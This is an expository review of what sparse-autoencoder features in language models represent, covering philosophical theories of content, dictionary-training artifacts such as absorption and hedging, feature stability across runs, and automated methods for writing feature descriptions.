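*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that features in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together) and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. On this view, neither pretraining nor fine-tuning makes features about the world itself. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly holds that models learn patterns in what people write about the world.

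Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, arguing that a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and training selected it because that information helped. The information can be indirect, as when people learn about quarks or ancient cities from books. When developers fine-tune a model for accuracy, success depends on the facts, so training keeps states because they track those facts. More tentatively, they argue that pretraining is sometimes enough. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because those positions determine which moves are legal.

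In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that teleosemantics became credible through examples of animals that dealt directly with their surroundings by feeding and fleeing, whereas a language model is connected to the world only through human raters. Williams's treatment of fine-tuning suggests a reply: raters give false answers low ratings because they are false, so truth does help shape the model, though through people. But raters can only reward what they believe. If they hadn't heard about Kraków either, they would keep rewarding "Warsaw", which supports the view that fine-tuned features are about human beliefs.

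That argument is weaker where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Suppose developers further train the model that has the "wait" feature on arithmetic problems, and a program rewards it whenever its final answer is correct. In pretraining, a real correction and a textbook author's staged slip predicted a restated step equally well, so the feature was at most about passages that read like corrections. In the new training, the feature helps if it leads the model to fix an actual mistake. If training preserves the feature for that reason, the feature comes to be about mistakes in the preceding step, even though its activations on old texts might not change at all.

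### Structural correspondence

Shea allows content to depend on structural correspondence as well as on correlations between a state and a condition. In structural correspondence, relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside. Williams's example is the place cells in a rat's brain, each of which is most active in one location. Cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected to each other, and models of route planning suggest that the rat uses this pattern of connections to find short paths.

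Language models contain similar patterns. Williams describes experiments in which activations for words such as "violet" and "turquoise" are about as similar to each other as the colours are. However, correspondences are easy to find, because almost any structure matches something. The distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but that wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. A correspondence matters only if the system's processing responds to the relations between its internal states and the system's success depends on how well those relations match the external ones.

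The first condition sometimes holds. In one experiment Williams discusses, researchers extracted the vector a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector to activations for "China" could lead the model to answer "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding this vector can't be the whole mechanism.

The second condition is harder to establish, because facts about the world and statistics about text often have the same structure. The model might be using the fact that turquoise resembles blue, or only the fact that people use the two words in similar contexts. Williams proposes looking for cases where the two structures differ. For instance, text may link Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. A researcher could shift the model's activations towards the real country-capital pairs, or towards the pairs most common in text, and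 see which shift improves the model's performance more. Performance would mean predicting likely text for a model with only pretraining, and giving true answers for a model also trained with human feedback.

In the closest existing experiment, researchers moved a model's activations for cities away from those a probe mapped to the correct coordinates, and the model got worse at naming the right countries. Williams points out that the researchers measured whether the model's answers were true, although it had only learned to predict text, and that they didn't test the rival correspondence.

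If structural correspondence determines some contents, describing features one at a time may miss them, because a single feature has no structure to match. In a set of features for cities, the relations between the features would form the map. Describing one feature as "mentions of Warsaw" would leave out those relations, which would explain how the model answers questions about distance.

Conceptual role semantics is a more radical option. It holds that a state's content comes from its relations to other internal states and requires no link to the world. That makes it easier to attribute meaning to a model trained only on text. But Harding argues that it can't explain how states come to be about the world unless it includes an account of reference or extends those relations beyond the model.

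### Externalism

Teleosemantics is a form of externalism, the view that content depends partly on facts outside the system. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, defend externalism for AI with an invented network called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her every weight and calculation without answering her question. The training history is more informative, because developers adjusted the network until its outputs matched the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same starting network could have learned to predict people's politics or favourite films.

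If externalism is right, a dashboard can't contain everything that determines a feature's content. Two features could have identical directions and activations but different contents, because training preserved them for different reasons.

An obvious objection is that language models have the wrong kind of history. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that externalist theories tie meaning to embodied action, social participation or inquiry that aims at truth, whereas these models acquire their representations by predicting text. Cappelen and Dever reply that existing externalist theories are too centred on humans. They think philosophers should first work out what bodies and communities contribute to meaning for humans, and then ask whether something else can make the same contribution for a machine. Text may already provide part of that contribution. *Beyond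 Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that the words in a model's inputs come with a history of people using them to refer to things, so the inputs are more than bare strings.

Lucie also points to a neuron in the middle of the network that outputs 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank answers that it means nothing on its own, because only the network as a whole assesses her. Externalism doesn't obviously help here, since the human assessors scored only applicants, not that neuron. The best reply works backwards from the output. If the neuron's activity tracks late payments, and the network's scores are accurate partly because it does, then the number is about late payments. If the neuron tracks no condition that helps make the scores accurate, then the bank is right that the number means nothing on its own.

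### Features that resist description

A feature can have a function and still have no short description. The strong feature hypothesis is that everything a model computes breaks down into directions, each standing for a single property that people can understand. If it were true, a large enough dictionary with good descriptions would be a complete account of the model. But finding many directions that fit this pattern doesn't show that all of them do.

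A network could contain features that don't correspond to anything in its input or output, much like the counter in a program that repeats a step ten times. The texts that activate such a feature might seem to have nothing in common. A feature's role can also vary with context. For example, it might mark singular nouns in one kind of sentence, while its strongest activations suggest something much narrower. And some of what a model knows may not be in any feature. A chess program that chooses a move by searching through thousands of positions need not have any single state that represents why the move is good.

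Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that some contents are "alien", because models learn under pressures unlike those that shaped human concepts. A model might group inputs into a category that no human language has a word for.

Accounts based on use partly answer this objection. The content of a counter is the number of steps completed so far, which is hard to identify from inputs and outputs alone but easy to state once we know what the program does. A feature that no single word describes can still be described in a sentence. The "wait" feature, for example, might be about passages in which an earlier calculation will soon reappear with one number changed. "A writer correcting a step" would then be a good approximation, and researchers could say where it is wrong.

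Williams and colleagues also question whether a network has one true decomposition. In their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them explain, predict and change what the model does. A dictionary could then be valuable even if some of its features had no expressible content. But accepting this view means giving up the hope of a complete catalogue, and it doesn't help with a feature whose function depends on a condition too irregular to state. Any short description of such a feature will be false of some of the inputs on which it performs that function.

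## How dictionary training shapes what a feature tracks

If a feature measures some state inside the model, its description can be wrong because the feature measures that state badly. SAE training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few active features. When two properties usually occur together, a feature may track one of them, a mixture of the two, only their combination, or one of them with exceptions. The outcome depends on the size of the dictionary and how many features can be active at once.

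Suppose the model represents the word "wait" with one direction and the opening of a correction with another, at right angles to the first. A token with one property has a vector of length 1 in that direction, and a token with both has the sum of the two. In the worked solutions counted earlier, 90 tokens have both properties, 10 have only the word and 10 have only the correction. A dictionary could spend one, two or three features on them:

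| Features | Squared error | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| One, pointing halfway between the two directions | 10 | 141 |
| Two, for the word and for corrections | 0 | 200 |
| Three, for both together and for each alone | 0 | 147 |

A feature that tracked only the word would leave an error of 1 on each of the 100 tokens that open a correction. A feature pointing halfway between the two directions reconstructs the 90 tokens with both properties exactly and leaves an error of 0.5 on each of the other 20, for a total of 10. With two features, giving each property its own feature removes the error with the least total activation. Adding a third feature that points halfway between them lowers that total further, because one activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ can replace two activations of 1 on every token that has both properties.

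The model's activations are the same in all three cases, but "the word 'wait'" correctly describes a feature only in the two-feature dictionary. In the three-feature dictionary, the closest feature fires on "wait" only where it doesn't open a correction. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call this last outcome composition. Their example is a "red triangle" feature that replaces separate features for "red" and "triangle". Composition isn't inevitable, since a real dictionary could often reduce its loss more by using the third feature for something unrelated.

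### Splitting and absorption

Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. For example, a punctuation feature may be replaced by features for commas, periods and question marks. No feature then fires on punctuation in general, although the decoder direction of each specific feature still contains a punctuation component. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an example from Google's Gemma 2 2B model, with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". The researchers don't consider this split a serious problem, because both features are easy to find and describe.

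Absorption is harder to notice. The general feature remains, but it stops firing on certain cases that a more specific feature now covers. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on every token starting with E except "Elephant".

Chanin and colleagues prove that this lowers the training loss. Let $v_E$ be the model's direction for "starts with E" and $v_L$ its direction for "elephant", at right angles and of length 1. Every elephant token also starts with E. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1:

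| Feature | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "starts with E" | $v_E - \delta v_L$ | $v_E$ |
| "elephant" | $v_L$ | $v_L + \delta v_E$ |

On "egg", the vector is $v_E$, so only the general feature fires, with an activation of 1. On "elephant", the vector is $v_E + v_L$. The general feature's activation is $1 - \delta$ and the specific feature's is 1, which gives the reconstruction

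$$(1-\delta)\,v_E + (v_L + \delta v_E) = v_E + v_L$$

The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, so the reconstruction error can't prevent absorption. The activations add up to $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest when $\delta = 1$ and the general feature doesn't activate on elephants. In the toy model, 5% of inputs have both properties and another 20% have only the general one. Full absorption then reduces the average sum of activations from 0.30 to 0.25. In the proof, the specific feature's decoder direction can grow longer than 1, which SAE training usually prevents. With its length fixed at 1, the sum still falls to 0.27.

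Similarly, a feature in one Gemma 2 2B dictionary seems to detect tokens that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short", where a feature for the word "short" fires instead. The decoder direction of the "short" feature has a "starts with S" component only about a fifth as large as the general feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly. Setting the "short" feature's activation to zero greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's decoder direction, zeroing the activation had no significant effect. The model therefore still used the information that "short" starts with S, even though the feature that seemed to represent this information didn't fire.

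They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. A dashboard doesn't reveal absorption because it shows the texts that activate a feature, not the ones where the feature should have activated but didn't. The gaps in Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature, which another feature fills, are consistent with absorption. A feature for reasoning in general could also fail to activate on corrections if a correction feature had absorbed them. That would not show that the model fails to treat corrections as reasoning.

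Bussmann and colleagues propose a partial remedy called a Matryoshka SAE. They divide the dictionary into nested groups and train each group to reconstruct the vector by itself. The features in the smallest group therefore have to cover general properties without help from the specific features that would otherwise absorb them. In a toy model, the general features kept firing when the specific ones did. In Gemma 2 2B, the method greatly reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse.

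### Hedging and the number of active features

The smallest groups in a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries, which have the opposite problem. In a narrow dictionary, a feature that mainly tracks one property often includes part of another property that has no feature of its own. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging. The single halfway feature in the "wait" example is an extreme case.

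In one experiment, researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with one feature on vectors built from two properties. When the properties occurred independently, the feature correctly tracked the more common one. When the second could occur only with the first, the feature included about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the two tended to occur together, a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented the mixing. When they tended to occur apart, the feature included a negative amount of the second property, and a stronger penalty didn't prevent this. In these last two cases, an SAE with two features learned both properties correctly.

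Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. Hedging changes a feature's encoder and decoder directions in the same way, while absorption makes them differ. Chanin and colleagues used the change in decoder directions to measure hedging in real dictionaries. They added 64 features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. The old features moved much more in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but some hedging remained even at 65,536. Making a dictionary smaller to avoid absorption therefore produces more hedging.

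A dictionary can also mix properties when it has enough features but can't use enough of them at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) trains SAEs on toy vectors that each contain, on average, two of five properties. These are BatchTopK SAEs, which set the average number of active features by keeping only the strongest activations in each batch of inputs. An SAE with an average of 2 active features learned all five properties, but with an average of 1.8 it moved away from the correct solution even though training had started there. The features for four of the properties each took on a component of the fifth, which was correlated with all four.

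A larger test used 50 properties, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with 11 active features learned all 50. With 18 active features, some features were mixtures but many were still correct. With 5, every feature was affected, yet the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary containing exactly the right directions. Researchers who choose the dictionary with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity would therefore reject the correct one.

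Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest checking how strongly decoder directions align with arbitrary inputs. Most properties are absent from any given input, so a direction that tracks a single property should seldom align with it. In the larger test, this measure was lowest at 11 active features. From similar measurements on language models, they conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too few active features. If so, many published descriptions cover only the largest component of a mixture. Some of the other components may be negative and have no sensible description, as when a "French poetry" feature contains a small negative amount of "Harry Potter".

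### Why a stable cue survives

So far, each property has had a single direction in the model. But writers correct their work in many ways, and the model's vectors may vary accordingly, whereas the word "wait" is always the same. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proves a theorem about this situation. It represents an activation vector as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

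where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as "wait", and $g$ varies randomly across $n$ other directions. Each coordinate of $g$ follows a normal distribution with variance $1/n$, so its average squared length, or energy, is 1 whatever the value of $n$. The dictionary already contains all $n + 1$ directions, at right angles to each other. The activations minimise the usual SAE loss, whose sparsity term, weighted by $\lambda$, is called an $\ell_1$ penalty.

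Because the directions are at right angles, we can find each activation separately. For a coordinate $x$, the best activation $z$ minimises $(x - z)^2 + \lambda |z|$. If $x$ is greater than $\lambda/2$, setting the derivative to zero gives $z = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ lies between $-\lambda/2$ and $\lambda/2$, the best activation is 0. The penalty therefore shrinks large coordinates by $\lambda/2$ and removes small ones.

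The cue has only one coordinate, so it keeps $a - \lambda/2$ however large $n$ is. The energy of the varied part is spread over $n$ coordinates with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{n}$. As $n$ grows, more of them fall below the threshold. In units of their typical size, the threshold is

$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

Let $\varphi(u)$ be the height of the standard normal curve at $u$ and $Q(u)$ the area beyond it. Averaging over the coordinates that exceed the threshold gives the energy that the activations recover from the varied part:

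$$2b^2\left[(1+u^2)\,Q(u) - u\,\varphi(u)\right] \;\le\; \frac{2b^2\varphi(u)}{u}$$

The inequality follows from the fact that $Q(u)$ is at most $\varphi(u)/u$. With $\lambda = b = 1$, the results are:

| Dimensions of variation $n$ | $u$ | Upper bound on energy recovered | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 16 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

A cue with $a = 1$ keeps an activation of 0.5, and so a quarter of its energy, in every row. If corrections differ in 64 ways, the dictionary will represent little about them except the word "wait".

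The effect depends on the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound falls to 5.4% only when the variation spans 1,600 dimensions. The effect is also weaker in TopK SAEs, which keep the $K$ strongest activations for each token and set the others to zero. The theorem's counterpart for TopK SAEs limits the recovered share to $\frac{K}{n}(2\ln 2n + 2)$. With $K = 1$, this limit is 18% at 64 dimensions and 1.7% at 1,024.

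The theorem is also highly idealised. It assumes a perfect dictionary, whereas a real SAE has to learn one, and the best possible activations, which a real encoder only approximates. It also allows negative activations. The most important assumption is that the varied part has no preferred direction. If the model had one direction that was active in every correction, it would behave just like the cue and survive the penalty. The theorem therefore shows why a feature might follow "wait" instead of corrections, but not that any particular feature does. The paper uses it to motivate experiments that change the input to test supposed reasoning features.

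### Whether the same features come back

Another training run might not produce the feature that a researcher has described. To test this, researchers train several SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, then match their features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same feature in another SAE. By this standard, only 30% of features were shared in dictionaries of 131,072 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in dictionaries of 32,768 features for the much smaller Pythia 160M.

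Some of the unshared features had convincing descriptions, so a good description doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear in another run. One of these features fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well it picked out texts that activate the feature, but the feature's closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

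In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2, an older model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The unstable features fired less often and mattered much less for reconstruction and for predicting the next token. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features.

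The unstable features' individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, as different pairs of axes can cover the same plane. This suggests the features weren't just noise. The region may be a real part of how the model works even if none of the individual directions is. In that case, describing one such feature would be like describing an arbitrary axis.

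The figures of 30%, 42% and 75% come from different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so they don't conflict. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls as dictionaries grow. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. This is the average similarity of matched features, not the share that pass a threshold. The average ranged from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common.

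Studies differ on which SAEs are most consistent across runs. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an $\ell_1$ penalty shared more features across runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite after choosing the most consistent settings for each type. They explain that the $\ell_1$ dictionaries contained more rare features, which lowered the average. The two studies used different models and measures, so it is unclear which ranking holds more generally.

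Features can be accurate even when they differ between training runs. In one of Song and colleagues' synthetic tests, a dictionary had 160 features for 80 true directions. The best matches to the true directions had an average similarity of 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. The dictionary had twice as many features as it needed, so it could represent the same direction in several ways.

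### Canonical units or atoms

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) found evidence that SAEs don't find a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. Adding some features from a larger SAE improved a smaller one, so the smaller one's list was incomplete. When they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, many features broke down into combinations of others. Chanin and colleagues describe related work in which an "Einstein" feature broke down into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Leask and colleagues recommend either looking for such a list by other methods or choosing whatever dictionary size suits the task.

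Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such units may exist after all. They assume that every vector is a sum of at most $K$ atoms, which are directions from a fixed, well-separated set. If the data contain enough combinations of atoms at varying strengths, no other dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer active features. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many active features for some vectors. The varying strengths matter, since the three-feature dictionary for "wait" worked only because the word and the correction always had the same strength. If their strengths varied independently, one combined direction couldn't rebuild every vector that contained both.

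Real dictionaries are probably smaller than the full set of atoms. Peng and colleagues prove that such a dictionary, if sufficiently accurate and with a suitable sparsity setting, still approximately recovers the most common atoms. The guarantee covers any atom whose frequency exceeds, by some constant factor, the combined frequency of all the atoms too rare to fit in the dictionary. Many features of small dictionaries should therefore persist in larger ones, and dictionaries trained on different data should share features.

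Tests of these predictions used dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two models that turn each text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26–59% of their features, while the directions from principal component analysis, an older method, overlapped by at most 15%.

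This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's much lower figure. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of a dictionary of 131,072, so a common core could recur across runs while most of the rare features changed. It is also compatible with Leask and colleagues' results if many features in smaller dictionaries are what Peng and colleagues call molecules, which are mixtures of atoms.

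Peng and colleagues' results on splitting seem to conflict with the earlier finding that absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow. In one case, a feature for inputs starting with "a" fired on 96% of those starting with "ab" in a dictionary of 512 features. This fell to 24% at 2,048 features but was back to 95% at 131,072. They had allowed more active features in the larger dictionaries, and the dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller ones just as many. The apparent effect of dictionary size may therefore come largely from allowing too few active features.

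The theory has not yet passed a test on the internal activations of a language model, the source of most features with descriptions. Its main theorem assumes that any two atoms sometimes occur apart. If two properties always occurred together in the training data, no dictionary could separate them. A second theorem covers general properties and their special cases. The features' directions are not unique in this case, so the theorem guarantees only that the features fire on the right inputs.

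### Recovering known directions

For real models, nobody knows the true directions, so researchers also test SAEs on synthetic vectors. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built each 100-entry vector from about 20 of 3,200 random directions. As in real text, some directions were far more common than others. They matched each SAE's settings to the data, giving it 3,200 features with an average of 20 active at a time. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three types, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

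When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it strictly limits the number of active features on every vector, which leaves less room for alternative solutions, whereas the other types can use more features on some vectors and fewer on others. But this advantage depends on choosing the right limit. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes another synthetic test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the limit rose from 20 active features to 50.

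BatchTopK failed here but succeeded in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's toy models, which had at most 50 directions, all at right angles, in a space of 100 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many directions as dimensions, which is closer to what researchers assume about language models. Given their results, good reconstruction is weak evidence that a feature matches anything in the model, and they report similar doubts about other standard measures on real models.

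A feature that reappears across runs is better evidence, but as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, this doesn't establish what the feature means. If a dictionary had room for only one feature in the "wait" example, every run would learn the same halfway direction, because that direction has the lowest error. The feature would be perfectly stable, but the labels "the word 'wait'" and "a writer correcting a step" would both still be wrong.

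## How candidate descriptions are written

A dictionary can have millions of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers use a language model, called the explainer, to read texts that activate a feature and summarise what they have in common. This method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which applied it to the neurons of GPT-2. For more than 1,000 neurons, the description accounted for most of the strongest activations, although OpenAI found most of these neurons uninteresting.

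### The standard pipeline

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source pipeline for describing SAE features that costs about $200 per million features. Each description depends on how the pipeline collects activations over a corpus, chooses examples for the feature, marks the active tokens and prompts the explainer model.

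One study ran 10 million tokens of general text through the model Gemma 2 9B in blocks of 256 tokens. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% never fired and 30% fired 200 times or fewer. With blocks of 1,024 tokens, only 5% never fired, and with a corpus closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired. A feature can therefore seem dead or obscure just because the corpus contains little of what activates it.

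For each feature, the explainer then receives 40 examples of 32 tokens each. Because the examples are so short, the explainer is more likely to describe nearby words. In a long solution, the mistake may come more than 32 tokens before "wait", so the example would include the word but not the mistake.

The choice of examples matters even more. Suppose the "wait" feature fires at 0.5 on the word alone and at 2.5 on the word in a correction, as it did with an encoder bias of −2.5. Suppose also that in a mixed corpus it fires on 800 ordinary uses of "wait" and 200 corrections. The top 40 examples would all be corrections, and a reasonable explainer would write "'wait' opening a correction". A random 40 would include about eight corrections, and the same explainer would probably write "the word 'wait'". Top examples favour narrow readings because they tend to have every property that raises the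 activation, so the explainer can't tell which properties are necessary for the feature to fire at all.

Paulo and colleagues found this pattern in a test on more than 500 features. Descriptions based on top examples were better at excluding texts that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the texts that did, especially those that activated it weakly. A 2024 blog post by the research group EleutherAI describes a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description that covers "stop" only after "don't" is too narrow, and one that covers every "stop" is too broad.

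Sampling from every activation level makes the second mistake more likely, because the description has to fit both strong and weak examples. In one illustration from Paulo and colleagues, the active words include "return", "retreat" and "regression". The explainer describes them as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, a description that would also cover "climb" and "turn".

Marking the active tokens, usually with double angle brackets, requires choosing an activation threshold. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) mark every token above 10% of the feature's maximum activation. For the "wait" feature, this would mark both ordinary uses and corrections, whereas a 50% threshold would leave the ordinary uses unmarked. They also show the explainer some texts that don't activate the feature. A smooth derivation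 among these texts would be evidence against the description "reasoning in general", which activating texts alone could not provide.

Finally, the prompt includes instructions to keep the description short. Dugan and colleagues allow at most 20 words, and Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer it needn't mention uninformative examples. Both instructions make descriptions easier to read, but they encourage the explainer to leave out exceptions.

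Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little higher than those by the open model Llama 3.1 70B, although they had not tuned the prompt for Claude. Both models' descriptions scored about as well as a person's. EleutherAI tried giving the model that writes the descriptions more information, such as the tokens a feature promotes, and asking it to reason step by step. Neither improved the scores much, and the descriptions often became vaguer.

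### When the corpus changes the description

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about this method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an older language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each corpus suggested a clear description of the neuron, but the three descriptions were unrelated.

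Other neurons behaved similarly. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four corpora, each neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Top examples for randomly chosen directions also showed patterns in 82% of sets, so a readable pattern is no evidence that the model uses that direction.

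Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to geometry. Each corpus occupies its own region of the activation space, and sentences that lie close together tend to be about similar things. The sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster, so they share a theme even if the direction as a whole doesn't track it. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that other annotators didn't. A few directions did behave consistently. Within a single corpus, the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23–30% of the word-neuron pairs tested, but this held in all four corpora for only 1.9%.

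The illusion may be weaker for SAE features, which are inactive on most text, whereas every sentence's BERT embedding has some position along every direction. But a corpus can still contain only some of the kinds of text that activate a feature. The "wait" feature appears to be about corrections when its examples come from worked solutions, but in novels its top examples might all be characters asking someone to stop. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every description on several corpora.

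### Agents that test their descriptions

An explainer can also write its own test sentences instead of taking them from a corpus. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides this work among several agents, all running GPT-5. One agent reads the ten texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four hypotheses, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. Another agent writes a sentence to test each hypothesis, and the system measures how strongly the sentence activates the feature. The agents then accept, reject or revise the hypothesis, or try another sentence. The final description combines the accepted hypotheses, so it can cover a feature with two unrelated triggers.

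For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as detecting negative contractions with "n't". The agents tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature seemed to be about locks that coordinate programs running in parallel, but its top examples didn't show whether the word "lock" alone would activate it. In the test, sentences about such code activated the feature, and "He turned the lock on the door" didn't.

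Han and colleagues measured the gain by having a language model write sentences from each description. A sentence succeeded if it brought the feature to at least half its highest activation in the top texts. Averaged over 12 layers in three models, the success rate was 59% for the agents' descriptions, up from 30% for Neuronpedia's one-pass method. The agents' descriptions were only slightly better for predicting activations on existing text, with an average correlation of 0.71, up from 0.64. The study tested only ten features per layer. The agents also start from top examples, so they may never propose a hypothesis about what activates the feature weakly.

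### Training an explainer on activations

The agents use each test result once, for the feature being tested. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use such results to train the explainer itself. Their explainer is a version of the model under study and takes the feature's decoder direction as input. They scale this vector to match the explainer's activations and add it at an early layer, at the position of a placeholder word in the prompt.

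He et al. first train the explainer to imitate Neuronpedia descriptions. For each new feature, the explainer then writes several candidates, and another language model writes texts that fit each one. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its texts. The researchers pair the best candidate with one that scored clearly lower, and train the explainer to make the better one more likely. They then repeat the process once, using the improved explainer to write new candidates.

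Across six layers in three models, the share of texts that strongly activated the feature was 10 to 27 percentage points higher than with Neuronpedia's default descriptions, and 3 to 9 points higher than with the best descriptions by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dissimilar features also received similar descriptions less often.

In one case, GPT-5 described a feature of Llama 3.1 8B as third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". A sentence with "checks", "signs" and "sends" produced no activation, which refutes that general description. The trained explainer described the feature as film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence listing three such titles produced an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value on Neuronpedia. But every title contained "Hates", so the sentence doesn't show whether the feature responds to film titles containing the word or only to the word itself.

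The training signal itself favours such combinations. With the same encoder bias as before, the "wait" feature would give these results:

| Description | Text written from it | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The word "wait" | "Please wait in the lobby." | 0.5 |
| A writer correcting a step | "That should be 102, not 112." | 0 |
| "Wait" opening a correction | "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, 17 × 6 is 102." | 2.5 |

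This feature fires on every "wait", so the first description covers all its activations. The third covers only the strongest, yet it wins because its text is certain to contain both properties. The same bias may explain a description that He and colleagues present as a success. It names the Dart programming language, one of its libraries, a file, a class and two programming concepts. A text containing all six activates the feature strongly, but some of them may be irrelevant.

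### Reading the direction alone

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also adds a feature's decoder direction to a language model's activations, but trains the model only to reproduce existing descriptions. The descriptions came from Neuronpedia, and another language model filtered out vague or poorly supported ones. The trained model needs neither a corpus nor activating examples to describe a feature.

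A judge model checked whether each new description agreed with Neuronpedia's. For features that had passed the same filter as the training data, agreement was 52.3% after the explainer was trained on 48,000 descriptions, compared with 1.6% before. Agreement reached 80.5% for the dictionary's lowest-numbered features, which Matryoshka training prioritises. The explainer also worked on a second dictionary for the same layer without further training, so it hadn't simply memorised one set of features.

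As Meng and colleagues point out, agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't make a description correct. Neuronpedia's descriptions come from top examples, so the explainer may have learned to reproduce their narrowness. But it sometimes departs from them. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained explainer wrote "forever", the word on which the feature's strongest activation always fell.

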